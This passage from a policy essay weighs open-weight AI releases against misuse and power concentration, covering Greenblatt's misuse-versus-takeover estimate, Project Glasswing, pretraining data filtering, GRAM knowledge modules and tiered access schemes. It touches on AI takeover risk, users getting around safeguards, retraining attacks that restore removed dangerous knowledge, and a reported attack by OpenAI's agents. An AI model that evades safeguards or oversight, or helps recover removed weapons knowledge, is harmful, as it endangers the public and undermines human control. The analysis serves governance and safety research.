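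A team that opens its model gets something in return, such as bug fixes and improvements from outsiders or a better reputation with recruits. Its rivals gain too, because they can study the model and build on it. If the other teams' choices are fixed, a team opens its model when doing so improves its own position more than its strongest rival's.

Suppose a leader has progress worth 100 and a follower has 80. If the follower opens its model, it might gain 5 while the leader, who already knows most of what is in it, gains 1. The gap would shrink by 4. If the leader opens its model, it might also gain 5, but the follower could gain 12, and the gap would shrink by 7. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that teams well behind have the most reason to open their models.

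A release can also greatly help a distant team without weakening the developer's position in this race. If the third-placed team rises from 50 to 75 but stays below the second, the developer's strongest rival is no better off. This may be one reason a company is willing to publish a model that thousands of small firms use.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from the economics of a single firm. The further a firm's model is ahead of other open models, the more reason the firm has to keep it closed.

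Both results fit the record fairly well, since Chinese developers publish while they trail and Meta kept its newer Muse Spark behind an API. The results also suggest that open models would usually trail even if no one worried about safety. If so, the practical question is more often whether to let a trailing developer publish than whether to delay a frontier model.

Mladenovic and colleagues define a good outcome as one that maximizes total scientific progress. Their model leaves out misuse and abuse of power, so if sharing never sets any team back, total progress is highest when everyone shares everything. The model explains why releases happen, but a government cannot use it to decide which ones to allow.

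Releases may also affect how hard the leaders race. Bostrom feared that openness would make developers neglect safety to stay ahead. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* presents a toy model in which open releases can reduce the incentive to race. In it, a closed developer earns in proportion to its model's lead over the best open one. If an open model is about to overtake the developer's current model, an upgrade will earn less than it otherwise would, so the developer has less reason to pay for it.

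An open model weakens a developer's reason to upgrade only if it overtakes the developer's current model. An open model that still lags behind lowers the developer's income by the same amount whether or not the developer upgrades. A government racing for military superiority would presumably care much less about lost sales, so this argument applies more to companies than to states.

### Deaths from misuse against larger risks

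So far *V* and *M* have been in made-up units. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tries to put real numbers on a release in a post on the forum LessWrong, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He considers open models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons, and guesses that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed, well-guarded models had this ability.

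Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt puts deaths from Covid-19 at around 30 million and thinks these open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or some pandemics much worse than Covid-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are.

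He values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, counting each life at $1 million to $10 million. To match that, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to add 0.1% to 1% to the world economy beyond what the same models would add if they stayed closed, and he doubts they are that large.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he is much more worried about AI taking control from humans. He puts the chance of this at about 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the leading companies retrain models and examine their inner workings, which may help make later systems safe. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He mentions that this awareness could also help prevent a coup, but concentrated power is a minor part of his argument.

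The expected toll, 20 percent of humanity, is about 1.6 billion people, so even a tiny change in it could determine whether open releases save lives overall. If a year of releases cut the toll by one part in 16,000, it would offset all the deaths Greenblatt thinks the releases would cause. An increase of the same size would double those deaths. He concedes that open models might make things worse by helping outsiders build more capable AI. The case depends on whether the net effect on takeover is good. He thinks it is, but says he does not fully justify that view.

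He would not campaign for such releases, which he compares to "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against the releases. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision.

Much of the benefit Greenblatt describes seems likely to remain even if open models lag behind the newest ones. A researcher studying how a model hides its intentions can learn a lot from last year's model, though the newest systems may behave in ways that older ones don't. Greenblatt accepts that the benefit would also shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. The value of open weights as a check on power also depends on the alternatives. Astral Codex Ten allows that people could stay independent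 of AI companies without open weights, but thinks the ways of doing so are "fewer and harder".

Greenblatt bases his limits on openness on capability rather than length of lag. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research considerably, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less confident about models that greatly speed up bioweapons research, but thinks the same is probably true of them.

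## Release methods meant to keep the check and lower the risk

Greenblatt's limits would stop some releases, but developers and researchers have also proposed ways to make a model less dangerous while keeping much of its value as a check on power. A developer can delay the release, let defenders use the model first, remove dangerous knowledge from it, or share it without publishing the weights. Each method should be judged by how much harm it removes and how much of the check it preserves.

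### Choosing a release date

A developer that delays a release has to decide when the delay ends. Outsiders can easily verify a fixed period, but its length doesn't depend on what the model can do. Six months would be needlessly long for a model that mostly translates documents and much too short for one that could help somebody make a pathogen.

A safety test measures the danger more directly. For open weights, it has to include attempts to retrain the model for harmful uses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Developers also usually run the tests themselves, and a company that earns money from a closed model has a reason to keep finding it unsafe to release openly.

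Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose a third approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai. They would weigh the danger of a release against society's ability to withstand it. A model might be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable later, for instance once DNA suppliers screen every order. This ties the release date to society's defences, which are what matter for harm. But they call for a "holistic judgment" and give no formula, so two careful people could choose dates years apart.

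Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is a rare example of a staged open release. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai cited the model's potential for misuse and first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write this account, which doesn't give the length of each stage or the partners' findings. The case shows that a company can stage a release and still publish the full weights, but not that the delay prevented any harm.

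It probably couldn't have prevented much, because Moonshot had already published Kimi K3 on 27 July. Cloutier and colleagues thought both models could do many of the same valuable coding tasks, so a criminal who wanted a strong open model didn't need to wait for Z.ai. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, observes that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation."

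A delay by the leading open developer has more effect, but only until another developer catches up. If the runner-up is two months behind and releases its model immediately, a six-month delay by the leader holds back criminals for about two months. It also weakens the check on power for only about two months, because customers and activists can then use the runner-up's model too. One company's delay therefore prevents little harm and weakens the check only slightly, unless its rivals agree to wait or the law requires them to.

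Casper and colleagues discuss technical options between a closed model and a published one. A developer could put part of the model on the user's machine and keep the rest on its own server, or encrypt the whole model and keep control of the inputs. Splitting the model is slow because the two parts have to keep exchanging data. Current methods for the encrypted option can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion. In both cases, the user still needs the developer's cooperation, so users can keep a model after its supplier withdraws it only if the full weights have been released.

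### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a defender-first window on a large scale in Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release the model to the public.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from 22 May, says the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

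Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

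Anthropic expected many more patches because it was still early in the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw becomes public. For *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records about five months after the launch. Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had reported less than a tenth to maintainers. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, or 0.8% of all findings, while its dashboard listed 421, or 1.6%. Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

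These percentages understate how useful the project was. They appear to cover only Anthropic's scan of open-source software, not the flaws that partners fixed in their own products, and many of the findings are minor or may turn out to be false. The timing is still worrying because, by AISI's estimate of the lag, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview by November, when many of these flaws were probably still unpatched. Too few people were available to check and repair the flaws, so paying more maintainers might have prevented more harm than extending the window.

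In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. His denial is hard to reconcile with the jump in cyber capability that AISI measured in Mythos Preview. His objection to the secrecy is stronger, although Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details, since publishing those of an unpatched flaw helps attackers.

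Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's choice of whom to protect. Starting with the makers of widely used software was sensible, because each repair protects everyone who uses the product. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of the company's announcement. Still, a newspaper or an opposition party had no right to be included. Having an independent body choose the members by published criteria would be fairer, but Anthropic would still control the model.

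A defender-first window does very little to check concentrated power while it lasts, because the company decides who may use the strongest model. Publishing the weights afterwards would restore much of the check, but Anthropic instead planned a general release under stronger safeguards, which it could enforce only by keeping the weights private. Even that kind of release can shorten the defenders' head start if users get around the safeguards. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, users apparently did so soon after Anthropic released Fable 5.

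### Publishing a model without the dangerous knowledge

Delaying a model's release means that all its abilities are further behind the frontier when it comes out, including harmless ones such as reading invoices. If a developer could remove only the dangerous knowledge, it could release a model at the frontier, where the check on concentrated power is strongest, while enabling less harm.

In the earlier example, a frontier release brought 10 units of check and 8 of harm, for a net value of 2. Suppose 5 of the 8 units of harm came from biology, and a developer could remove 4 of them but would lose half a unit of check because the model would be less useful to some biologists. The net value would then rise to 5.5 without any delay. Benefit and harm would no longer have to peak together, so step 3 of the objection would fail. This would be especially useful in biology, where a short delay does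 little.

The simplest method is to remove dangerous text from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training documents for a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed any document that contained at least two of the terms and decided whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents needed no review, and the review used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

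The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on dangerous biology text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

That is a large improvement, though 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion tokens used to train each model. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding enough good text to train on, but researchers don't yet know how much of an obstacle that is.

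Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions using relevant text they supplied. An added safeguard helped, but none of their defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. A person who already has the right papers may therefore get substantial help from a filtered model. Someone who doesn't know which papers to look for would probably get less, since experts search better than novices, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

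Results from other models vary. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a baseline of random guessing, and kept the models' useful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They suspect that results depend on how developers filter, which is hard to check because developers often don't say how much text they removed.

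### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model that nobody can use for legitimate work on the missing subject. A developer that also wanted a version for vaccine researchers would have to train a second model, at great expense. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

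For each sensitive subject, such as virology, GRAM adds a module of extra parameters to the model. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general parameters, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can keep the module for a trusted laboratory and delete it from the version it publishes. With four modules, a single training run can produce sixteen versions of the model, each with a different combination of modules.

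Roland and colleagues tested the method with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised body of code. They scored a model on each subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it could predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

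GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering when every training document had an accurate subject label. When half the documents had no label, GRAM lowered the average score on removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering lowered it only to 0.85. This difference could matter in practice because nobody can label a frontier developer's training data perfectly. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

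A score of 0.60 is far from ignorance, partly because any model that has learned general English can predict a fair amount of a virology paper. Removal worked better in larger models, relative to ordinary models of the same size, though the largest model tested had only 5 billion parameters. But larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in a shorter account of the work. The score also measures only how well a model predicts text, not how much it helps with a real attack, which someone deciding whether to publish a model would need to know.

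The simulated attackers were also weak, retraining each model on about half a million tokens, roughly one 600th of the most that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of what even filtering removes. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, therefore overstates the result when he says in a company press release that a model released this way "behaved as if it never learned that information", even under simulated attack.

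GRAM is a promising laboratory result, but Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

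A model can be good at nearly everything people pay for without knowing how to make a virus more infectious. Hacking is different, because finding a flaw in a program mostly takes the ability to read code and notice where it could go wrong, which programmers also need to fix bugs. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities as "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which Tse and colleagues cite. This suggests that the capabilities came from general training in coding and not from hacking manuals that Z.ai could have left out.

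GRAM's results don't show that a developer can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while ordinary code went into the general part of the model. Deleting the module makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but probably does much less to stop it from finding flaws in software. Casper and colleagues still list this separation as an open question.

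Even successful removal would eliminate much of the check. Coding is one of the most valuable uses of AI, and Hugging Face needed a model that understood hacking to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. If developers published models without cyber skills and kept the full versions, only they would have one of the abilities that Davidson and colleagues think could help someone seize power.

Removing knowledge from a model therefore looks more promising for biology, while delaying release looks more promising for hacking, at least where people can patch the flaws in time. A developer could do both by publishing a model without dangerous biological knowledge a few months after defenders had begun using its cyber skills.

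### Tiers and thresholds

Two proposals offer ways to decide which models need these measures. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access in which a developer may publish a model only with credible evidence that people can manage its risks. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model with ordinary precautions, while a yellow one calls for a staged or restricted release and a red one has to wait. They would judge an open model by the most dangerous version that skilled people could make of it, so it would reach a given danger level at a lower capability than a closed model would.

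Their advice to use lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier is too lenient. They reason that releasing such a model adds little risk, but the added risk depends on which open models people already have, and a model well below the frontier may still be the most dangerous one anyone can download.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose giving regulators more of the decision. The lowest tier contains deliberately limited teaching models that anybody could download. The middle tier is for research and business, with stricter identity checks for more capable models. The top tier is for vetted organisations, and its models' weights are never public. A model's capability, independence, field of use and safety record can each indicate a tier, and the model goes into the highest one indicated. Models that can work for long periods with authority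 to act for a user would tend to go into the top tier, which would probably rule out publishing many of today's leading open models.

A limit on capability eventually weakens the check more than a limit on timing. If regulators banned open models better than the closed frontier of December 2026, open models with a six-month lag would reach the limit in June 2027 and stop there. By December 2028 they would be two years behind. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle kept doubling every four months, closed models could by then handle tasks 64 times as long as the permitted open models could. The open models could still do simple work such as reading invoices, but they would be a much worse fallback for a country that lost access to American AI.

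Tse and colleagues' framework could avoid some of this, because its limit would rise as defences improved. But a government that preferred to keep people dependent on closed models could neglect those defences, and the limit would stay where it was. Nobody has yet tested any of the three schemes as a binding rule across several developers. The closest example is Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which was voluntary.

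### Checks that need no public weights

In a 2023 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues discussed other ways to achieve the aims of open source. According to Toh and Jain's summary, Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release and gated access, which would preserve many of those aims. For example, an outside researcher can look for flaws in a closed model if the company grants enough access.

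Other arrangements could restrain a leader more directly. Outsiders could share control of a developer's main decisions, or a law could guarantee several independent bodies access to its best models. A government could pay for computing power that universities and small companies could use. Each would provide something an older open model cannot, but a leader would have ways to escape them.

| Arrangement | What it adds to an older open model | How a hostile developer could escape it | How a hostile government could escape it |
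|---|---|---|---|
| Gated access for vetted users | A newer model | Close their accounts | Order the company to cut them off |
| Shared control of a developer | A say before anyone builds or uses a system | Hide a project | Replace the other decision-makers |
| Guaranteed access for several independent bodies | AI as good as the leader's | Secretly give them a weaker model | Suspend the guarantee in an emergency |
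| Public computing power | Chips that outsiders lack | Refuse to let its models run there | Decide who may use the machines |
| Outside evaluators | A view inside the company | Show them a different model | Bar them on security grounds |

Outside evaluation has produced the most results so far. Anthropic reports that AISI found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Governments and defenders could learn this before the public had the model, which an open release would not have allowed. But AISI could run the test because Anthropic cooperated, and an executive planning a coup would not volunteer the system they intended to use.

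A government order cut off gated access for Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. A law guaranteeing access might not have helped them if the same government could suspend that law. Shared control and guaranteed access for several bodies are still mostly proposals, so there is little evidence of how well they would work under pressure.

The clearest advantage of downloaded weights is that they keep working after cooperation ends. But they don't help outsiders discover a secret project or get the leader's newest model. Evaluators and shared control might stop a plot much earlier. Public computing power would make the weights more useful to people without their own servers. Spreading that computing power across several countries would make it harder for any one government to shut down.

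One compromise would be to give several independent bodies, such as a court, a university and an allied government, copies of a closed model's weights to run on their own machines. The developer could no longer cut off their access, and the public would not have the model. However, each copy would be another target for thieves, and a single leak would amount to a public release. Casper and colleagues discuss locking a model to approved hardware, which might make a stolen copy useless, but they doubt it would be practical for most purposes. Whoever ran the approval system could also gain a new way to switch the copies off.
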